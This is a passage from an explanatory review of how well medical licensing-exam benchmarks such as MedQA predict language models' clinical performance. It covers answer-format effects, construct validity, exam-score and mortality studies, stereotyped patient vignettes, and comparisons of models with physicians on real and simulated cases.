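| AlphaMed (7 billion parameters) | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |

Taveekitworachai and colleagues interpret the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini as a sign that these models use the multiple-choice format as a cue. Part of the drop occurs because the models can no longer guess from the answer options. The questions also differ between columns, because a language model first selected those that could be answered without their options.

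AlphaMed's fall from 40.5% to 9.5% is far too large for either explanation. Its developers trained it with rewards for choosing the right letter, which seems to have tied its knowledge to that format. A chain-of-thought prompt raised its short-answer score by 15 points, so the model had at least some of the knowledge needed. Such training does not always have this effect. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves with multiple-choice rewards, it scored 39.3% on multiple choice and 46.3% on short answers.

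Before training, the same Qwen model scored 13.4% on multiple choice, below the average of roughly 17% expected from blind guessing across the four sets. It scored 61.5% on MedQA when Huang and colleagues tested it, so most of the answers marked wrong here were probably ones the scoring program couldn't read. In all of these experiments, a change of format could lower a score without any change in medical reasoning.

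A list gives a model several chances, so higher scores are no surprise. A stricter measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives full credit if the correct answer comes first, half if it comes second, a third if it comes third, and nothing if it is missing:

mean reciprocal rank = average of 1 / (position of the correct answer)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.9% on this measure, and its lists averaged 3.4 items. Combined with the 68.5% in the table, this score implies that the correct answer came first in at least 49% of the lists, about as often as Gemini was right when it gave a single short answer. In up to 19% of the lists, Gemini included the correct answer but ranked another answer above it.

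Sometimes an answer other than the one in the key may also have been right. In a version of MedQA with several valid answers per question, Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that models could recognize valid answers even when they missed the one in the original key. Doctors work with ranked lists when they make a differential diagnosis, so a ranked list of answers is closer to their work than a single letter.

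### Adding wrong options

Guo and colleagues also changed the number of options. They started with the correct answer and one wrong option, then added a second and a third wrong option. Accuracy fell each time, which they interpret as models having trouble distinguishing the correct answer from plausible alternatives.

Guessing is enough to explain how accuracy on MedQA falls as answer options are added. A model that guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer guesses right half the time with two options, a third of the time with three and a quarter with four. Its accuracy should therefore fall half as much from three options to four as from two to three. The smallest Qwen2.5 model tested lost 14 points and then 7, and the largest lost 7 and then 4.

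On the *JAMA* cases, the largest Qwen2.5 model lost 10 points and then another 7.1, while guessing would predict a second drop of 5. Here the extra option seems to have caused the model to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The effect is small, but it appeared on real cases and not on exam questions.

### Removing an image that the question needs

Unlike the tests described so far, some remove information needed to answer the question, which makes a high score suspicious. One such experiment removed the images from *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, which were selected by hand because nobody should be able to answer them without the picture. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20% on average.

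| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered | Without image, all wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Four of the models did much better than chance without seeing the picture. GPT-4o scored low because it usually declined to answer. A doctor should do the same when a scan is missing, but declining lowers an exam score.

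The last column shows that the other models' scores fell to about the level of chance when the wrong options were replaced, even though the correct answer was still in the list. If the models had memorized the correct answers, the change would have made little difference. Their advantage must have come from the original wrong options, some of which probably fitted the written case poorly and could be ruled out. Students also rule out options this way, but it means that some of the points on these questions don't come from reading the image.

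Replacing the wrong options had the opposite effect when the models could see the image. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so the new options must have been much easier to reject with the image in view. A seemingly neutral change can make a question harder under one condition and easier under another.

In another test, the researchers swapped the image for one that supported a different option, so that the correct answer changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers see this as a sign that the models rely on learned links between images and answers. A more charitable explanation is that the unchanged text still described the original patient. When the history suggests one disease and the image another, it's not obvious that the model should follow the image.

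### What "pattern matching" can still mean

People use "pattern matching" to mean several different things, and the evidence for each varies a lot. The crudest meaning is reciting memorized questions, but results on exams held after the models' training data ends show that this can't explain the top scores.

It can also mean working from the answer options. This was a serious weakness in ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which lost a third or more of their points when the expected answer was removed from the options. It now seems to be a minor weakness for strong reasoning models on text questions, since Gemini 3 Pro lost three questions without options. It remains a bigger concern for questions with images, and GPT-5.2's poor results on altered *JAMA* cases suggest that models may still too readily pick an answer from a bad list.

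A third sense is following a habit despite a fact that rules it out. In the follow-up to Kim and colleagues' study, the best model still missed a quarter of the questions designed to provoke this, but the physicians missed a third. If these errors meant that the model doesn't really reason, they would mean the same for the physicians.

Recognizing typical cases is a large part of medical expertise. When a patient on lithium develops a tremor after starting a thiazide, an experienced doctor may think of toxicity at once, without working through how the kidney handles salt. None of these experiments shows whether a model derives that answer or recognizes it, and the model's written reasoning can't show this either, because it may not reflect what produced the answer. For the patient, it matters more whether the doctor or the model notices when the pattern doesn't fit, for example because her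 lithium level is zero. On text questions, the strongest models of 2025 noticed such mismatches about as often as five doctors did.

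## What a licensing exam measures in a doctor and in a model

State boards use exam scores to decide who may treat patients, although candidates take the exam at a computer without seeing a patient. This makes sense if people who do well on the questions also tend to care for patients well. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The "construct" is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, depression or, here, the ability to practice medicine.

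Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and set out the kinds of evidence that bear on it. For a licensing exam they come to this:

- Content: the questions cover the work in sensible proportions. An exam with fifty questions on rare tumors and none on drug interactions would fail here, however good each question was.
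- Criterion: scores go with an outcome that matters, such as whether patients survive. When the outcome comes after the test, this is predictive validity.
- Convergence and discrimination: scores agree with other measures of the same ability and don't simply follow an unrelated one, such as reading speed.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that evidence of validity supports or undermines an interpretation of test scores, rather than the test itself. On that view, scores on the same 300 questions can justify a conclusion about a medical graduate without justifying it about a language model.

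### Exam scores and patient deaths

The argument for trusting the exam in people runs like this:

1. Everyone who gets a license has also had years of supervised clinical training.
2. Among people with that training, higher exam scores go with better care.
3. So a doctor's score is informative about the care that doctor will give.

Norcini and colleagues tested the claim about better care directly in 2014. They found that international medical graduates who did worse on the USMLE had higher patient mortality a decade later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a British study of exams and professional discipline, called theirs the only study at the time of exam performance and patient outcomes.

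Norcini and colleagues published a larger analysis of Pennsylvania hospital records in 2024. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same records with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied the internal medicine certification exam instead. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs that exam, reported similar results for the open-book questions that certified doctors answer every quarter (ABIM, 2025).

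| Study | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norcini and colleagues, 2024 | 196,881 hospitalizations | USMLE score one standard deviation higher | 5.5% lower odds of death in hospital |
| Abulela and colleagues | 150,907 patients, same records | USMLE score one standard deviation higher | 6% lower odds of death in hospital |
| Gray and colleagues | 455,120 hospitalizations | Top and bottom quarter of doctors | 8.0% fewer deaths within 7 days, 9.3% fewer readmissions |
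| ABIM | Over 260,000 hospitalizations | Top and bottom quarter of doctors | 8% fewer deaths within 7 days, 5% fewer readmissions |

These differences are small in absolute terms. About 2.7% of the patients in the Pennsylvania reanalysis died in hospital, so 6% lower odds means roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Abulela and colleagues also found that differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because people who failed the exam were never licensed and so are not in the data.

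The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) makes several criticisms of the 2024 Pennsylvania study. The most serious is that a hospital patient has many doctors, so nobody can attribute a death or recovery to one of them. Residency programs also select on USMLE scores, so high scorers get better training and better jobs, and the post suggests that college grades in organic chemistry would probably predict mortality just as well. The reanalysis gives some support to the idea that such data reflect differences between doctors well beyond their scores. In its final model, patients of internationally trained doctors had 17% lower odds of death than patients of US graduates, a bigger gap than the one for exam scores.

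Gray and colleagues accounted for the hospital, which should remove most of the advantage of working at a better one, but this doesn't remove the advantage of a better residency. They also found that supervisors' ratings at the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes, which is surprising because the supervisors had watched these doctors work and the exam board had not.

All four studies in the table come from people connected with the organizations that run the exams. In ABIM's study, the patients' outcomes date from the two years before the doctors took the test, so the scores didn't predict them. Still, the results agree in direction across different exams and patients. I think it is fairly well established that patients of higher-scoring doctors have slightly better outcomes, but how much of that is due to the doctors' knowledge is unknown.

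### Carrying the argument over to a model

Every doctor in these studies had finished medical school and trained under supervision. The data can therefore show how outcomes vary with exam scores among trained doctors, but they can't show what a score predicts without that training.

Citing human validity studies in support of a model's score means extrapolating from doctors to models, and a deliberately naive calculation shows why that is unreliable. The average candidate gets about 74% of Step 2 CK questions right, and the pass mark of about 60% is two standard deviations lower, so one standard deviation is about 7 points. A model that scores 96% would be about three standard deviations above the average candidate. If each standard deviation corresponded to 6% lower odds of death, the model's patients would have 17% lower odds of dying (1 − 0.94³) than an average doctor's. That figure isn't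 credible, because the model can't examine a patient or notice that one looks worse than an hour ago.

Even in people, medical knowledge is only weakly related to skill at the rest of the job, though people tend to assume that one implies the other. *An examination of the relationship between clinical skills examination performance* (2003) compared Step 2 scores with scores on a clinical skills exam for 6,372 international graduates and 858 US students. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, so the two exams shared between 3% and 14% of their variation. Measurement error lowers such figures, but they still give little reason to think that one exam can replace the other.

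Licensing systems can cope with this by testing clinical skills separately. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the United Kingdom, where medical students take a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and then a practical assessment based on situations from medical practice. A model with only a MedQA score has taken the equivalent of the first test but not the second. The paper also asks readers to imagine hiring a junior doctor, "Dr. A.I.", who has excellent USMLE results, and to consider what else they would want to know.

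Models can also have gaps that a medical student would not have. AlphaMed, for example, did far worse when it had to write a short answer than when it could choose from a list. A student who can choose the right answers could also write most of them without the list, so examiners have little reason to check students for this gap.

A model's abilities can still be related to one another. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnell and colleagues in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) accounted for 82% of the variance in language models' results on 27 cognitive tasks. A model that is strong on one such task is therefore probably strong on many. It is unclear whether this extends to getting a history from a frightened patient, and Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that concepts developed for people will fully fit AI systems.

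High-scoring doctors have better outcomes, possibly because they know more medicine or because their scores won them places at better hospitals. The outcome studies can't separate these explanations. If knowledge explains the difference, some of the benefit should carry over to a model with the same knowledge, but none of it carries over if the explanation is hospital placement, because models don't do residencies.

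Exam vignettes also don't test whether someone can pick out the facts that matter, because the writer has already done so. An exam for doctors can leave this skill untested because their training covers it. Alaa and colleagues found far more medical concepts in real clinical notes than in MedQA vignettes, and many of those in the notes were irrelevant to the decision at hand. They also found that MedQA favors questions about diagnosis over questions about treatment.

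### Checking MedQA against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that licensing exams work for language models as they do for people. They want researchers to check a benchmark's validity before using it to test models. They tried this with MedQA, using records from a large academic medical center.

For each MedQA question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, one study found ten notes by doctors that listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". It then tested seven models on both the questions and the matched cases. Its main measure, α, is the share of matched cases a model got right, counting only cases whose exam question it had also answered correctly. If MedQA predicted real decisions perfectly, α would be close to 1.

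The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper itself. If p is a model's accuracy on MedQA and r its accuracy on the hospital cases, its accuracy on cases whose exam question it got wrong is (r − αp) / (1 − p). This assumes that all the figures cover the same questions.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases after a right exam answer (α) | Cases after a wrong exam answer |
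|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Most of the models did much better on real cases when they had answered the matching MedQA question correctly. Biomerge, for example, got 49% of cases right when its exam answer was right and 19% when it was wrong. Alaa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that right answers on MedQA don't strongly predict right answers on real cases, because α, a model's accuracy on the cases that go with right exam answers, is little higher than its overall accuracy. But the overall accuracy already includes those cases, which makes the difference look smaller. Exam knowledge seems to have helped a good deal, though never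 enough to make a model reliable.

The other result is stronger evidence against using MedQA to choose between models. Llama 3 ranked sixth of the seven models on the exam but first on the hospital cases, while GPT-4 ranked second on the exam and sixth on the cases. Across all seven, the rank correlation between the two is about zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which explains part of the mismatch. Seven models is also a very small sample, and none of them was a reasoning model.

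The matching is rough, as Alaa and colleagues admit. An exam question and a hospital note can share the answer "heart failure" but require quite different knowledge. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the validation scores, so that patient data can stay in the hospital. Researchers could then use those scores to rank benchmarks, as they now rank models.

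### The case against exams and the case for a cheap screen

Deborah Raji, one of the paper's co-authors, criticized current benchmarks more bluntly with other colleagues in the journal *NEJM AI* in February 2025. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they call the benchmarks distracting and argue that exams miss the complexity of real cases, can't be adapted to different clinical tasks, and reflect what physicians know but not what nurses and other staff know. Raji told Science News that researchers use exams largely because they are easy to find, upload and run. Raji would rather start from the questions people actually put to these systems, records of how hospitals use them, and deliberate attempts to make them fail.

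The complaint about convenience is hard to dispute. A review cited in the same article found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data. But Raji also said that multiple-choice questions are "not indicative" of real doctors' performance, which goes too far. The outcome studies have faults, but they found that exam scores, unlike supervisors' ratings, were linked to deaths.

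Some critics of exams, including Sun and colleagues, say that benchmarks still have a use. Alaa and colleagues, who are also critics, expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to reproduce results and evaluate new models. Anyone can run MedQA in an afternoon, but a hospital trial needs the hospital's cooperation, which most researchers can't get.

The best argument for keeping exams is that clinical work requires the knowledge they test. A model that doesn't know that thiazides raise lithium levels won't warn a doctor who is about to prescribe one to a patient on lithium, however well it takes a history. A low score can therefore be reason enough to reject a model for clinical work, even if a high score doesn't show that the model is fit for it. Kim and Yoon (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance, which is reasonable for a rough screen.

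How useful an exam is as a screen depends on how many unsuitable models it fails. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are good enough for some clinical task and all 20 pass the exam. If 30 of the other 80 also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is good enough from 20% to 40%. If all 80 pass, the chance stays at 20%. The second case is now the realistic one at the human pass mark, since even small models score above 60% on MedQA. A screen for current models needs a higher pass mark or harder questions.

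A low score also needs checking, because it can result from refusals or a scoring program that can't parse the replies, rather than from missing knowledge. A gap in knowledge matters only if the job requires that knowledge. A tool that only turns recorded consultations into notes may not need the knowledge to choose a drug.

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks how people would have reacted if OpenEvidence had announced a poor USMLE score instead of a perfect one. Would they have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative or treated the result as a weakness to fix? A company that treats the exam as a screening test should be ready to accept a bad result and should claim much less for a good one.

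### Stereotypes about who gets a disease

Exam scores can't reveal some failings because no question tests for them. An exam vignette usually states the patient's age and sex, and sometimes race, so the model doesn't have to choose the patient's demographics. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to write the patient cases themselves, so the models had to make that choice.

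The researchers chose 18 medical conditions and wrote 10 versions of the prompt, each specifying a US population. Each of the two models answered every version 100 times per condition, producing 36,000 vignettes in total. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the published share of US patients in a group from that group's share in the vignettes. If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black and the published figure was 40%, the misrepresentation would be +20 points. They counted differences of more than 20 points in either direction as significant.

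| Measure | GPT-4 (earlier study) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a race misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

Black patients were typically overrepresented in conditions that people already associate with them, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. Women were underrepresented by a median of 27 points in o3-mini's vignettes and 23 in R1's. Each model generated 1,000 vignettes per condition, so gaps this large can't be due to chance.

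Some of these gaps could arise even if a model has learned the correct proportions. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a woman is a sensible choice each time someone asks for a typical case, but 1,000 such requests would then produce only women. This fits the gender results, where both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex was in the majority.

Always picking the largest group explains the results on race less well, because it should often produce White patients in the United States, and both models tended to write too few of them. Another possibility is that the models confuse a higher rate of disease with a larger share of patients. If a disease is twice as common in a group that makes up 14% of the population as in everyone else, that group accounts for only about a quarter of the patients (0.28 / 1.14), so a model that gives most of its patients that background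 greatly overstates the group's share. Docking and colleagues read 20 of R1's traces and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" where the model was choosing a patient's background, but no figures.

The paper suggests that reasoning at length may strengthen stereotypes by stating them explicitly. Twenty traces are weak evidence for that, and the GPT-4 figures come from an earlier study whose prompts were not identical. It is safer to conclude that reasoning training did not remove the stereotypes in two models that answer over 90% of MedQA-style questions correctly. The paper did not test whether the same associations affect diagnosis or treatment. They would matter most for a patient who doesn't fit the stereotype, such as a White man with lupus. A teacher who used these models to write practice cases would pass the stereotypes on to students.

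## How exam scores compare with results on patient cases and with real users

A medical exam's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast performance on the task that matters. For language models, this depends on whether the models that lead on the exam also lead on the task, and on how far their scores drop. Suppose three models score 96%, 90% and 80% on MedQA, then 66%, 60% and 50% on hospital cases. MedQA could be used to choose the best of the three, but its scores would overstate each model's accuracy on hospital cases by 30 percentage points.

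Rank correlation measures whether two tests put models in the same order. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was about zero for the seven older models that Alaa and colleagues tested on hospital cases. Later studies cover stronger models, and several include doctors, which helps show how hard the cases are. If a model drops from 95% on an exam to 70% on patient cases, and doctors get 50% on the same cases, the drop may partly reflect harder cases.

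### o1-preview and doctors on written cases

The first large comparison of a reasoning model with doctors came from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, without the word "superhuman". These are some of its results, with physicians working without AI:

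| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the exact or a very close diagnosis, 70 hard published cases | 88.6% | 72.9% | Not compared |
| Perfect marks for written reasoning, 20 teaching cases in four stages | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Deciding on management, five cases (median score) | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosis, six cases never made public (median score) | 97% | 92% | 74% |

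o1-preview leads GPT-4 in every row, as it does on MedQA. The lead on the six unpublished cases could easily be due to chance, though. Brodeur and colleagues also found no significant advantage over GPT-4 or doctors in naming the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which may matter more for safety than the average score.

The 47-point gap in management, compared with about 16 points on MedQA, looks too large to reflect skill alone. Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians mark o1-preview's answers and took the other scores from an earlier study, so differences in marking may have contributed. The rubrics also award points for each item covered, which probably favors a model that writes at length over a doctor who writes briefly.

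The hardest material was 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and included it somewhere on its list in 78.3%, both well below its 95% on MedQA. It also outperformed physicians on the 101 cases for which their results were available, so much of the drop comes from the cases being harder.

The puzzles are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. It got 79.8% right among those published before its training cutoff and 73.5% among those published after it (P = 0.59). Judging from the percentages, only 34 cases were new, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory.

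Two smaller studies are less favorable. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, models matched or beat physicians on factual questions in a prenatal diagnosis exam, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. But on questions about a patient case, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. The comparison is with only one senior specialist, but it shows that a model can do well on factual questions and still be weaker on patient cases in the same field.

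In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, the best models, including DeepSeek-R1, diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly (64%). Reasoning models did slightly better than ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 47 cases, the margin of error on a single score is about 14 percentage points, so the study could have missed a useful advantage.

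### Patients in an emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues' last experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital. The full version of o1, GPT-4o and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three stages of the visit. Two other physicians rated the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

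| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. Both physicians narrowed the gap as more information came in, and by admission o1's lead was down to two patients.

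This is some of the best evidence in the models' favor. The records were real and had not been cleaned up for a test, yet o1 still outperformed practicing doctors. It also did better than GPT-4o overall, as its exam scores would predict. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' diagnostic performance is not just an artifact of vignettes. He added that this doesn't mean deploying a model makes a difference to patient care.

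The experiment tested second opinions based on text, after someone else had seen each patient, chosen what to ask and written down the findings. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions often depend more on how urgent a case is and where to send the patient than on the exact diagnosis. Two physicians are also a small sample of the profession.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield says the paper doesn't analyze which patients the model got wrong. If its errors cluster among older people or those with unusual symptoms, a good average score wouldn't mean the model is reliable for them.

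### Naming every plausible diagnosis

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, seem at first to contradict this. They tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from a medical manual, asking in turn for the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

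The 80% failure rate depends heavily on the definition of failure. The questions ask the solver to select everything that applies, and any missing or extra choice counts as a failure. If a question lists ten diseases and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. For the woman on lithium, a model that selected lithium toxicity and four other sensible possibilities but missed a sixth would fail, as would a model that selected only stroke.

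Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the list of possible diagnoses included the right one, while Rao and colleagues checked whether the list matched the answer key completely. o1-preview can therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Strict marking probably doesn't fully explain the weakness, because average accuracy, which seems to allow partial credit, was also about 21 points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis.

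Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. No clinicians took the test, so the study has no data to support that comparison. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and the models might have produced better lists of possible diagnoses with them on.

They propose a new score, PrIME-LLM, which plots accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon and measures the area. If the accuracies in order around the pentagon are r₁ to r₅, the score works out as

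PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

The score is roughly the square of accuracy, so it widens the gaps between good models. A model with 90% accuracy in every area scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, although Rao and colleagues say that plain accuracy obscures important differences.

The result supports using exams to rank the models. Reasoning models averaged 0.76 on the new score, compared with 0.67 for the other models, and the o1 models beat GPT-4o, as they do on MedQA.

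### Having to ask for the facts

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to request the history and test results that an exam vignette supplies. Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026) describes it as an "orchestrator" that uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. In this kind of test, a model would learn about the lithium patient's new blood pressure drug only if it asked about her medicines.

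In Microsoft's first results, published in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that the company's system solved up to 85% of *New England Journal* cases, while 21 experienced physicians solved 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues, which doctors routinely consult in practice.

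The study published in *Science* in October 2026 gave the physicians reference materials. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the very hard cases and the physicians solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal*, 2025, no reference materials | 85.5% | 20% | 65.5 points |
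| *New England Journal*, 2026, with reference materials | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The objection was fair and may explain part of the original gap, though the cases and physicians may also have differed. A large lead remains. The 33-point lead on the emergency cases is more important and harder to dismiss, because those cases are typical, while the journal's are rare puzzles that a generalist would normally send to a specialist.

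The result also shows that a system built for the purpose can collect facts well from a simulated case. Qiu and colleagues' earlier results on MedR-Bench had suggested otherwise, but those came from models tested on their own. MAI-DxO adds a panel to the underlying models, so its success doesn't show that a chatbot with the same MedQA score would ask equally good questions.

Simulated patients don't forget a drug, misunderstand a question or get worse while waiting for a test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

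### Choosing drugs and procedures from hospital records

Most of these tests cover diagnosis. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench to test treatment decisions, using 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database. In one task, the model sees part of a patient's drug list and chooses what is missing. In the other, it chooses which procedures the patient should have. Each question has eight options, several of which may be right, and some of the wrong drugs would interact dangerously with the right one.

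| Model | Drugs | Procedures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 73.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4% | 69.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-max | 44.6% | 68.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 64.9% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 scores about 96% on MedQA, so the drop is more than 30 points. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from bad judgment. The answer key records what the hospital did, and another doctor might reasonably have prescribed something else. No doctors took the test, so we don't know whether a good human score would be 70% or 95%. Selecting every right option out of eight is also harder than picking one out of four.

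Ren and colleagues ran 19 small open models on both MedQA and MR-Bench, which makes it easier to check whether MedQA ranks models in the right order. The rank correlation, calculated from their results, is about 0.53. That is close to the 0.59 that Kim and Yoon found, and much higher than the zero for Alaa and colleagues' models. Qwen3-8B came first on both tests, but Med42-v2-8B came fifteenth on MedQA and fourth on MR-Bench, and BioMed-R1-8B came second on MedQA and ninth on MR-Bench.

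MedQA is a less reliable guide to whether medical training has improved a model. Google's MedGemma 4B scored 13.5 points higher on MedQA than the general model it was built from, but 10.2 points lower on MR-Bench. Huang and colleagues' m1, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, gained 13.7 points on MedQA but lost 1.3 on MR-Bench. Ren and colleagues suspect that training data drawn from exams or written by other models doesn't reflect real records well.

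That isn't the usual result in their own tables, where all nine medical models built on Llama improved on both tests. The Llama models started from a much lower score on MR-Bench, around 29%, so medical training had more room to raise it. A higher MedQA score after such training is some evidence of real progress, but a hospital that wants to use the model would need to check it on hospital data.

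### General models and doctors' search tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are tools for doctors that answer from the medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared them with general models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions. Human experts wrote a rubric for each HealthBench question, listing criteria that are worth points. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in the official setup, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of points earned.

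| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The systems rank in almost the same order on MedQA and HealthBench (rank correlation 0.9), with the same one first on both, but the gaps are much wider on HealthBench. OpenEvidence trails GPT-5 by 6.6 points on MedQA and by nearly 23 on HealthBench, where it scored lower on completeness, communication and attention to context.

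HealthBench scores can depend on which model grades the answers. Ren and colleagues had two models grade the same 500 answers, which a small model had written. GPT-4.1 scored them at 24.7%, and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, scored them at 42.0%. This 17-point difference is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and o1-preview on MedQA.

The NYU study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models and had three AI judges instead of one. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak reports that peer reviewers raised contamination as a major limitation, because general models may have learned the benchmarks' answers in training. Contamination probably adds at most a few points to a top MedQA score, so it could explain part of a 6-point gap but little of a 23-point one, unless it affects HealthBench much more.

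In response, the researchers added a better test, with 100 questions based on what physicians had really asked. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing its source. The general models again received the best ratings. Two outside experts told Spichak that this test was the most compelling part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also said that fluent, conversational answers give general models an advantage in such ratings.

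OpenEvidence called for a retraction, citing the contamination problem and accusing the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to build a rival product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study. The complaint about reproducibility has some merit, because the researchers published only examples of the 100 questions.

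### The opposite result a few weeks later

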